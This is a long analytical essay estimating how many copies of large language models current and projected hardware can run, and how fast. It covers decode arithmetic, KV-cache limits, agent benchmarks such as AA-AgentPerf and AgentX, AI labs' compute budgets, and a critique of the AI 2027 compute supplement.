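Training should therefore receive a share α/(α + β) of the total. For smaller models trained on more text, Villalobos and Atkinson's figures correspond to α = 0.7 and β = 1.2, which puts training at 37%. One budget would be ten times the other only if the trade were ten times better in one direction, and Erdil sees no evidence of that. The most likely way for him to be wrong is that companies run out of ways to reduce the compute inference needs while demand keeps rising, in which case inference would use far more compute than training. He also leaves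 out memory limits and assumes that a company knows in advance how much people will use its model.

Erdil's argument affects which model a company trains, though it doesn't limit how many copies can run at one time. If the company in the first example expects to run its model on the training cluster for 360 days after 90 days of training, then with a one-for-one trade it would do better to train for 225 days and run the model for 225. The cluster could then run 2.5 times as many copies, or 3.2 million at the same utilization as in training, and they would do 56% more work in total. Few companies could wait 225 days while their competitors released new models, and the trade is probably worse than one for one. Still, a company that plans to run a great many copies has a strong reason to train a model that needs less compute per copy.

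A count of copies also misses any improvement in what each one can do. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* combines the two effects in one formula:

output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)^*c*

Here *c* measures how much inference a company can save by training more, and Epoch thinks it is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If so, doubling both the training and inference budgets quadruples output. With four times the hardware and a training run of the same length, output would rise 16-fold. Under the Chinchilla rule the number of copies would only double, so each copy would have to do eight times as much work. That seems too optimistic as a general rule, because Epoch expects this trade-off to hold over only a few factors of ten, and more training eventually stops helping with any given task.

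## How many copies can given hardware run at once, and how fast?

Hardware runs fewer copies than its FLOP/s alone would allow. The size of the gap depends on how many copies share the chips, how much text each copy keeps in memory, and how fast each copy runs. The same hardware can run many slow copies or a few fast ones, so a number of copies means little unless the speed is also given.

### Prefill and decode

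A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the new input tokens together and stores the results in the KV cache. During decode, it has to finish each token of the answer before starting the next.

The parameters are stored in memory beside the processor, which must load them before using them. In prefill, the processor uses each load for thousands of input tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the loading. In decode, each load produces only one token per copy, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for parameters to load.

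Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from a simple formula for decode, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token:

time per token = the longer of (bytes of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ FLOP/s)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can load per second. Take Mistral Large 2, a French model with 123 billion parameters, on a server with eight H100s. The parameters fill 244 gigabytes, and the eight chips together load 26.4 terabytes a second:

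244 GB ÷ 26.4 TB/s ≈ 9.2 milliseconds per token, or 108 tokens per second

The arithmetic for one copy takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so a server running a single copy leaves its processors idle more than 99% of the time. Additional copies can use the same load of parameters with almost no loss of speed until the arithmetic takes as long as the loading, which happens at about 300 copies on an H100. Beyond that, each added copy slows all the others.

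The KV cache usually sets a lower limit, because the chips must also load each copy's cache separately at every step. Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes for each token of text, and the server has 396 gigabytes left for caches. With Erdil's figures, the best possible speeds are:

| Copies | Text per copy (tokens) | Loaded per step | Tokens/s per copy | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
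| 1 | very short | 244 GB | 108 | 108 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 280 GB | 94 | 9,400 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 604 GB | 44 | 4,400 |
| 11 | 100,000 | 640 GB | 41 | 450 |

A server can run a hundred copies with little slowdown to each if they work with short texts. If each copy works with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, only 11 fit in memory, and the server's total output is 95% lower than with a hundred copies on short texts. These figures assume that the chips load data from memory at full speed, but in practice they reach perhaps 75% of it.

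Newer models store much less per token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token. The compression adds arithmetic for each token, which can become the bottleneck once texts are longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A rack of newer chips

Nvidia sells its GB200 and GB300 chips, both from the Blackwell generation, in racks of 72 that work almost like a single machine. In its May 2026 analysis of computing shortages, Epoch AI calculates what such a rack can do when running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active. Epoch AI assumes that each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

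Prefill takes the rack about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. In decode, the rack loads 500 gigabytes of parameters for every token, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, or 868 milliseconds for the whole answer. This time is the same however many users the rack serves at once. Loading the cache adds about half a millisecond per user over the whole answer.

Because prefill keeps the processors busy and decode keeps the memory busy, companies run both at once. The rack processes new requests with the arithmetic that decode leaves idle, a technique called chunked prefill. The time to serve a batch of *B* users is then:

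the longer of 1.5*B* milliseconds and (869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

With 100 users, a batch takes 0.92 seconds and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. With 870 users, a batch takes 1.3 seconds and the total rises to 667,000 tokens a second. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic is the limit and the total stops growing, so doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each. With requests of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches this limit at 130 users.

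These are ideal figures, so Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The best fit assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The low bandwidth figure also covers the time chips spend sending data to each other, which Epoch didn't model separately. These corrections reduce the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

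Epoch then estimated what all the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025, with about 3.4 million chips, could write if every user got at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing its totals by 35 gives a number of copies. A site the size of Abilene, with the equivalent of 400,000 GB200s, would have about 12% of those chips:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens/s, all Blackwell racks | Copies, all Blackwell racks | Copies, 400,000 chips |
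|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 67 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 20 million |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 14 million | 1.7 million |

Even with the longest requests, one large site could run more than a million copies of this model. But Epoch guesses Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the totals would be lower for a leading model. The bottom row is too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch assumes the model reads every request from the beginning. An agent on a long task keeps most of its text in the cache and reads only what is new.

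Far more agents could run on cheap models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on how many such agents could soon exist worldwide at nearly 2 billion.

### The cost of speed

A company that wants faster copies can put fewer on each replica, so the chips have fewer caches to load. It can also spread the replica over more chips, so each chip loads a smaller part of the parameters. But the chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes a few millionths of a second, however little data it involves. Erdil adds this delay to the formula:

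time per token = (layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange) + the longer of loading and arithmetic

More chips shorten the second term but lengthen the first, so beyond some number of chips the model gets slower. Without this delay, a company could keep quadrupling the speed each time it doubled the cost per token.

Erdil's full model also accounts for limits on how much data the chips can exchange. In this model, an economical setup of eight H100s runs 58 copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 61 tokens a second each. The fastest setup doubles the speed to 122 tokens a second but uses 48 chips for a single copy, about 350 times as many chips per copy as the economical setup.

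He also finds that a model's top speed falls roughly with the square root of its size, so a model four times larger writes about half as fast. This fits Amodei's observation that larger models and better chips had roughly cancelled each other out. Doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20% when texts are short.

Speculative decoding avoids part of the delay. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, keeping those that pass. This guarantees the same quality as if the large model had written everything itself. Erdil estimates this can double the speed at the same cost per token.

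Results for Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, published on 23 November by MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware tests, show the same trade-off. With 1,536 requests at once, each got about 32 tokens a second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). With five requests, each got 161. The busy system produced 61 times as many tokens a second in total, at a fifth of the speed per request. Nine in ten requests got their first token within 9.2 seconds on the busy system, compared with 0.2 seconds on the quiet one.

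### The calculation in AI 2027

Dean works out both ends of this trade for AI 2027. His compute supplement imagines a chip that the leading company designs for itself in 2027. It has the computing power of 100 H100s, the memory bandwidth of 200 and 17.8 terabytes of memory. The model has 10 trillion parameters at half a byte each, or 5 terabytes, and every chip holds one replica. Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes:

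17.8 − 5 − 1.8 = 11 TB for caches

11 TB ÷ 440 copies = 25 GB per copy

720 TB/s ÷ (5 TB + 11 TB) = 45 tokens per second

A thousand such chips would therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. At the other extreme, Dean spreads each replica over ten chips and runs only ten copies on it. The ten chips load 5.3 terabytes per step, which allows each copy about 1,350 tokens a second, but the thousand chips then hold only 100 replicas and run 1,000 copies.

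These divisions are correct, but the 440 doesn't follow from the inputs Dean lists. He assumes 20,000 tokens of text per copy, 250 layers and 50,000 numbers per layer for each token. A standard model stores two sets of those numbers, called keys and values, at half a byte each:

2 × 250 × 50,000 × 20,000 × 0.5 bytes = 250 GB per copy

At that size, only 44 copies fit on a chip, or 44,000 on a thousand chips. To fit 440 on a chip, the company has to compress the cache tenfold, which Dean doesn't mention. He may have assumed it or made a mistake. The compression is realistic, since a standard technique already shrank the caches of the leading open models that Erdil examined in 2025 by a factor of 4 to 12.

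A more serious problem is that Dean counts only memory bandwidth. At 440 copies and 45 tokens a second, each chip would have to perform:

440 × 45 × 2 × 10¹³ FLOP ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

That is twice the chip's 8-bit peak. If the chip runs twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, it would have to work at 100% of its 4-bit peak, leaving no time for prefill. At the 65% of peak that Epoch found in real tests, the copies would write at most 29 tokens a second with 4-bit arithmetic and 15 with 8-bit.

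The fast extreme needs much less arithmetic, but it ignores the delay between chips. Erdil counts four exchanges per layer and a minimum of 6.8 microseconds for each on an H100 system:

250 layers × 4 × 6.8 microseconds = 6.8 milliseconds per token

This alone would keep a copy below 150 tokens a second. Speculative decoding could double that, and a chip built for inference could have much shorter delays. Erdil notes that Groq, which makes such chips, was generally two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia hardware. Several hundred tokens a second therefore seems possible for a model with 250 layers, but 1,350 would need exchanges about ten times faster than those on an H100 system. Dean says he assumes the connections are good enough.

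### From 300,000 copies to 600,000

For the scenario itself, Dean chooses points between the extremes. The company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, and has more chips each quarter. The last column below compares the arithmetic the copies would need with the chips' 8-bit peak:

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips | Copies | Tokens/s per copy | Parameters | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
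| First | 4,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 174% |
| Second | 6,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 195% |
| Third | 8,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 114% |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 52% |

The numbers for early 2027 look too high by a factor of about two to three, unless the chips do 4-bit arithmetic at close to their theoretical limit. The final figure of 600,000 copies is easier to reach, because by then the model is only a fifth as large. Dean's summary gives a higher figure for the end of 2027, about a million copies, each running at 500 words (roughly 670 tokens) a second. That would need 2.6 times the total output in his own table.

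Several of the inputs come from the scenario, and current hardware or models can't confirm them:

- **The 6% share.** Dean calls his forecast of how the company divides its compute a best guess. He keeps this share small because the company would have plenty of AI researchers but too few chips for their experiments.
- **The chip.** Forty GB200s have the same computing power as one of these chips, but less than half its memory and bandwidth. Dean expects AI to help the company design it.
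- **The size of the model.** Dean gets 10 trillion parameters by extrapolating from GPT-4. The drop to 2 trillion happens because AI researchers in the story make algorithms far more efficient, even as the model progresses from the level of a median human researcher to superintelligence.
- **The length of text.** Each copy keeps an average of 20,000 tokens.
- **The balance between speed and number.** Dean speculates that the company would value both about equally.

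The size of the whole fleet, 15 to 20 million H100e by the end of 2027, is also a forecast, but it has better support. If the company had the chips and wanted more copies, it could raise the share above 6% or run each copy more slowly.

### Tests with recorded agent sessions

Since mid-2026, two benchmarks have measured how many agents real hardware can serve. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced the first in June. The company, which tests AI models and hardware, recorded coding agents fixing problems in public software projects. The benchmark replays these sessions, which last up to 200 turns, on the system being tested. Requests average about 27,000 tokens and reach 131,000.

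The test adds agents until the system becomes too slow, then searches for the exact maximum. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, it does this at three levels of service:

| Minimum speed (tokens/s) | Longest wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10 seconds |
| 60 | 5 seconds |
| 180 | 3 seconds |

Three quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must start within the time limit. Artificial Analysis reports the result as agents per megawatt and updates its charts as manufacturers tune their systems. Blackwell chips did far better than the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia says the GB300 served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at the fastest level.

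That comparison somewhat overstates the newer chip's advantage, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. The factor of 20 also applies only at 180 tokens a second, where the fast connections between a rack's 72 chips help the most.

Multiplying agents per megawatt by 1,000 would overstate the number of agents a gigawatt data centre could run, because Artificial Analysis counts only the electricity used by the accelerators and their memory, and leaves out CPUs, networking and cooling. Epoch's figures for GB200s imply about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per chip, or between 2.5 and 3.1 kilowatts with cooling and other overhead. If an accelerator draws 1.2 kilowatts, the overstatement would be a factor of 1.7 for a gigawatt of IT power, and 2.1 to 2.6 for a gigawatt of total power.

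*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes the second benchmark, which SemiAnalysis released in August. It replays 393 sessions that the firm's staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These sessions involve much longer texts. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and one in a hundred had more than 675,000 tokens of input. SemiAnalysis measures how speed, waiting time and total output change as it adds sessions, instead of fixing a few speeds.

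An agent's text grows with each turn, but almost all of it is already in the cache. In these sessions, the system could reuse more than 95% of the input. The hard part is keeping the caches available, since a system that drops one has to process the whole text again. In one test of another model, memory was divided among four groups of chips, and sessions kept returning to groups that didn't hold their caches. As a result, only 29% of the input was reused, when 96% was possible.

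Quilici and colleagues also report how much text fits in memory. A server with eight B300 chips held about 43 million tokens of cache for 384 sessions, and one with eight B200s held 22 million for 196 sessions. Both work out to about 112,000 tokens per session. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200 but held nearly twice as many tokens, because the parameters take up the same space on both and all the extra memory is available for caches.

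The same test allows a rough estimate for a gigawatt. The B200 server ran 24.5 sessions per chip, and a gigawatt of IT power supplies about 480,000 GB200s, which use the same kind of processor:

480,000 × 24.5 ≈ 12 million sessions

This is the number of sessions that a gigawatt of chips could keep open, with no guarantee of speed. The replay follows the original timing, so at any moment some sessions are waiting for a tool to finish or a person to reply. The B200 server also had to fetch almost 20% of the input from slower memory outside the chips. If each session were guaranteed 60 tokens a second, the number would be lower, perhaps by a large factor.

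DeepSeek V4 Pro is also smaller than the models the claim is about. SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 have roughly as many parameters as Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s, so a company has to spread it over more chips.

### What the tests mean for the AI 2027 estimate

Dean's figure of 20,000 tokens of text per copy looks low. The average request in AA-AgentPerf is a third longer, and the median request in AgentX is more than four times as long. With 88,000 tokens per copy, Dean's chip would hold 100 copies instead of 440.

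But he also assumed a much larger cache per token than current models need. His 25 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens comes to 1.25 megabytes per token. If DeepSeek V4 Pro uses half a byte per parameter, the B300 server has about 1.5 terabytes left for 43 million tokens, or 35 kilobytes each. At that rate, 88,000 tokens take up 3.1 gigabytes, and about 3,600 copies would fit on Dean's chip.

Whether the chip could do the arithmetic for that many copies depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token. If it uses all 10 trillion, the chip couldn't keep up with even 440 copies. But DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, about 3%. A 10-trillion-parameter model with the same proportions would need about half of the chip's 8-bit peak to run 3,600 copies at 45 tokens a second. The real limit would be lower, because relating each new token to 88,000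 earlier ones also takes a lot of arithmetic.

So Dean's 440 copies per chip may be several times too high for a model that uses all its parameters, and several times too low for a sparse model with a compact cache, which is what today's leading open models are. At the slow end of his range, correcting his assumptions therefore seems as likely to raise the number of copies as to lower it. The speeds he expects are more doubtful.

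### Agent capacity is growing faster than FLOP/s

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they are a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. In November, Li (2026) introduced an alternative for Epoch AI, the Inference Performance Index, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model already has 262,000 tokens in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones. It accounts for memory size, memory bandwidth, connections between chips and low-precision arithmetic.

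By this measure, the capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Each unit of computing power could therefore serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. The 90% range for the growth in capacity is 4.2- to 5.1-fold, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

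Most of the difference comes from Blackwell, which by mid-2026 made up 50% of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its capacity for agents. In the index, one GB300 equals eight H200s. The GB300 has about twice the H200's memory and 1.7 times its bandwidth, so neither alone explains a factor of eight. Connecting 72 chips instead of eight makes a large difference, because all 72 need only one set of parameters between them.

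A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte. A server with eight H200s has 1.13 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 16 gigabytes per chip for caches. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, which leaves about 274 gigabytes per chip, or 17 times as much. The rack's advantage in practice is smaller because the chips also have to read those caches at every step, and because a company can link several H200 servers over a slower network.

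The index describes what the hardware could do with perfectly suited software. When Epoch ran Kimi K3 on GB300s, throughput was about half what Epoch's model predicted. Estimates of copies based on the index should therefore allow for a similar loss, at least for new models that engineers haven't had long to optimize. If the loss stays about the same from year to year, it reduces the number of copies but not how fast that number grows.

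Growth will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and a total can't keep growing 4.6-fold when the additions to it grow only 3.3-fold. The 3.3-fold rate is close to the 3.4-fold yearly growth in inference capacity that Epoch AI projected in May, based on trends in computing power and memory bandwidth.

Epoch expects the next generation, the Vera Rubin VR200, to serve about 2.2 times as many agents as a GB300, a smaller gain than the eightfold step from the H200 to the GB300. Nvidia rates Vera Rubin at 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with about 15 quadrillion for a GB300. If the Vera Rubin figure is per chip, peak arithmetic speed will rise 3.3-fold, more than the number of agents served. Counting FLOP/s understated the growth in copies during the past year, but it could overstate growth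 for fleets that switch to Vera Rubin in 2027.

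## How much of a company's compute is free to run copies?

The counts of copies so far assume idle chips, but a leading AI company has hardly any. Its chips serve customers, run experiments and train the next model. To run a million copies for its own purposes, the company has to take chips away from one of these jobs. This is technically fairly easy, but the company would lose a lot of revenue or research.

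### From training to inference

The chips used to train a model can usually run copies of it too. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on a range of chips, including Amazon's Trainium. According to Tom's Hardware, the company describes its compute in the filing for its share sale as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

Training demands more of the network than inference does, because all the chips in a training run have to exchange results after every step, while a replica needs fast connections only among its own chips, usually a few dozen at most. A network built for training is therefore more than adequate for inference, although older servers run far fewer agents per chip than Nvidia's newer racks.

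Anthropic says that clients in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region. A site in Tennessee can't serve all of them, but it can run copies that work for the company itself, since those can run anywhere.

Software is probably the most troublesome part, because engineers have to tune a model for each kind of chip, and rushed changes can go wrong. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Anthropic's botched attempts to free up capacity made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse at least three times, and one of these faults lasted more than a month.

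Part of training is already inference, because every attempt that a model is writing during reinforcement learning is a copy at work. In the earlier example of a cluster with 160,000 H100e and a model with a trillion active parameters, utilization was 10% for inference and 40% for training. Each token therefore needs:

2*N* ÷ 0.1 = 20*N* of chip capacity for writing

6*N* ÷ 0.4 = 15*N* of chip capacity for learning

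Writing therefore uses 57% of the cluster, even if the company trains the model on every attempt. The whole cluster could run 320,000 copies, so about 180,000 would be running at any moment during this stage of training. A company that trains this way already has software that runs its model on its training hardware, so to put the copies to work it mostly has to give them real tasks instead of practice ones.

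### The rental of Colossus 1

The clearest case of a large training site switching to another use is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which xAI built to train its Grok models. In May 2026 SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, rented the whole site to Anthropic, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. Anthropic said the capacity would directly benefit paying subscribers. On the day of the announcement, it doubled most subscribers' five-hour Claude Code limits and removed a tighter limit for peak hours. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the compute would go mainly to inference. The handover took weeks, and Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up.

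SpaceX had wanted to keep training at Colossus 1. It planned to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away, but ran into delays that an ageing network made worse, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The site's chips were also poorly matched to each other. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* lists roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. When all of them work on one training run, the fast chips finish each step early and wait for the slow ones.

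The South Korean broker Mirae Asset put xAI's utilization at 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. That is one broker's figure, and Grok may also have had too few users to keep the site busy. Mixing chips does much less harm in inference than in training, because each replica runs independently and can use a single kind of chip. Hardware is therefore easier to move from training to inference than back.

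A company can also lose capacity it rents. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that by November Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it. But the fixed terms end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, quotes Elon Musk as saying that SpaceX might need to take the capacity back if compute became extremely scarce. So Anthropic could lose these chips just when it most wanted to run more copies.

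### Where the compute goes now

Financial documents and press reports give a rough division for two companies:

| Company and period | Compute spending | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about $5 billion | about $2 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at least 51% | at most 49% |
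| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 66% | at most 34% |

OpenAI's 2024 figures come from documents it showed investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the last cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about 900,000 of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents.

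Anthropic's numbers are more reliable because they come from its filing, but the filing combines training, research and the company's own use of Claude, so outsiders can't tell how many copies already work for Anthropic. The last column includes free access, which Tom's Hardware estimates accounted for at most 7% of spending in the first half of 2026.

At Google and Meta, the AI developers also compete for compute with the company's other businesses. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would support its core business, which includes the systems that choose which posts and advertisements users see.

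The training run that produces a released model takes a small share of a company's R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. They put it at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they sold stock. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, since experiments leave chips idle more often. The data end in 2025.

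Final training runs are a small share of annual compute spending partly because they are short. OpenAI's cost about $500 million in 2024, or 7% of its compute spending. If those runs all took place within three months, they would have used about 29% of the company's average number of chips during that time. Estimates of chip counts are consistent with this. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which is 16% to 40% of the 250,000 that Dean estimates OpenAI had on average in 2024.

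The share of a company's compute used for a training run seems to have fallen since. GPT-6 Astra trained on about 250,000 H100e, if its chips were GB200s. OpenAI's fleet would have passed 3.5 million H100e around the middle of 2026 if it grew steadily towards the 7 million expected at the end of the year. On those assumptions, Astra's run would have used only about 7% of the fleet.

The number of copies OpenAI could run therefore depends much more on its fleet and how it divides those chips than on the hardware used for its last training run. In the earlier example, one H100e runs about two copies of a trillion-parameter model at 10% utilization. At that rate, the 900,000 H100e that OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025 could have run about 1.8 million copies without using any chips that served customers, but all of its research and training would have had to stop. The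 number would be lower if the copies had to read a lot of new text.

### The division in AI 2027

Nobody expects a company to stop all its research to run copies. Dean's supplement to AI 2027 has the most detailed projection of what a leading company might do instead:

| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 | Dean's reason for the 2027 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% | With AI doing the research work, compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck |
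| Synthetic data | 20% | 22% | Later stages of training need more of it |
| Training runs | 40% | 20% | The company does no large pretraining run in 2027 |
| External use | 33% | 13% | The company delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research |
| Research automation | 1% | 6% | More AI researchers would have too little compute for their experiments |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% | Cheaper models check about half of what the others read and write |

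This division of compute is a guess that assumes the scenario's rapid progress. The late 2027 figures are for a company that is racing its rivals and has AI researchers already better than people. A company with weaker models would have less reason to cut external use or give so much compute to experiments.

The monitoring figure for late 2027 also doesn't follow from his method. He assumes the checking model uses a tenth as much compute per token and reads half the text, so monitoring should take a twentieth of the compute for external use and research automation combined. This gives the 2% in the table for 2024, but only about 1% for late 2027.

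Dean's starting point for training runs looks too high. He gives them 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, whereas Epoch estimates that the final runs took about 7% of spending. The categories differ, since Dean's can include failed runs and models that OpenAI never released. Still, the gap fits the earlier finding that companies put a smaller share of their chips into any one model than he assumed.

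Dean expected external use to take 30% of compute in 2025 and 28% in 2026. External use took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. It took at most 34% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, which was closer to Dean's forecast.

If the share of compute that serves users fell to 13% by late 2027, that would be a large change for companies that need revenue to pay for their chips. But a smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer customers. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, even as that share of its compute fell. The company says lower prices this autumn came partly from efficiency, which lets the same chips serve more people.

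In Dean's forecast, only the 6% of compute for research automation counts as copies working for the company, although copies also run under most of the other headings, where they write synthetic data, practise tasks in training, answer customers and check each other's output. An estimate of the labour available to the whole economy should also include external use, which brings the share to 19%. Dean's company averages 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027, so each additional percentage point would provide 150,000 H100e, enough for about 300,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Those chips would have to be taken from another use in the table.

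### The price of a copy in a shortage

The real cost of running a copy is whatever else its chips could have done. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate for chips that would otherwise serve customers. In the first half of 2026 the company earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving the customers who paid it:

16.29 ÷ 2.38 ≈ $6.80 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving

An agent like the one in the first section, which uses 31 cents' worth of chips an hour, would then cost Anthropic about $2.10 an hour in lost revenue. The $2.10 is an average, and the next customer might pay less. Anthropic also pays part of its revenue to resellers. But the company says demand exceeds its compute, so it could probably sell most of any capacity it freed up.

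About two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending still goes to research, training and internal use, presumably because the company expects those to earn more in the long run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan works, Anthropic will want to run more copies internally and give them more compute for experiments, but both uses will need the same chips.

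SpaceX, by contrast, now makes more than half its money renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, while Musk sidelines internal projects such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

Amodei said in May that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80-fold a year in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Before it rented Colossus 1, Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster between 1 and 7 p.m. GMT, when Europe and America are both at work. OpenAI was short of compute too. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up some opportunities because it lacked processing power, as *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports, and it dropped its video-generation model.

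Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure comes from the number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate for all providers, both of which had grown about tenfold in a year.

Epoch also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple might, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. It estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply 20 billion tokens a second with short requests, but only 500 million with the longest ones. The shortage should therefore be worst for agents that work with long texts, which are the copies that matter most here.

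These comparisons are rough because token counts mix large models with small ones. If people switch to small models that have become good enough, demand for tokens can grow tenfold without requiring ten times the compute. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 is more direct evidence of a shortage, because chips normally get cheaper as they age.

Some capacity is free even in a shortage, because demand varies over the day. Alderson (2026) explains in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that Anthropic introduced its peak-hour limits to move usage to times when it had more capacity. In quiet hours, a company can run copies for work that can wait, such as reinforcement learning or its own agents, without displacing customers. No company has published how much capacity is free in those hours.

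If demand kept growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year. In that case, Epoch expects the price of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Each copy a company ran for itself at busy times would then cost it more in lost revenue than it does now.

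## How many human workers would the copies equal?

A million copies would probably do the work of either more or fewer than a million people. Copies write faster than humans can think and can work through the night, but they may need many tokens to finish a task, and some of their attempts fail.

The difference in hours is the easiest to calculate. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and a copy can work all of them:

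168 ÷ 40 = 4.2

If copies matched people in every other way, a million of them would therefore replace 4.2 million full-time workers. In practice, agents spend some of their time waiting, and few people have enough work for an agent that never stops. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to more than two and a half copies working around the clock.

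Speed adds another factor. *Counting AGIs* quotes an early estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing 10 words a second. Epoch AI takes 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought, so each copy would be about 1.6 times as fast as a person. With the longer hours:

300,000 × 1.6 × 4.2 ≈ 2 million workers

This assumes that a word from GPT-4 is worth as much as a word of human thought, which is hard to justify. A problem that takes a person one sentence to solve may take a model several pages, or the other way round.

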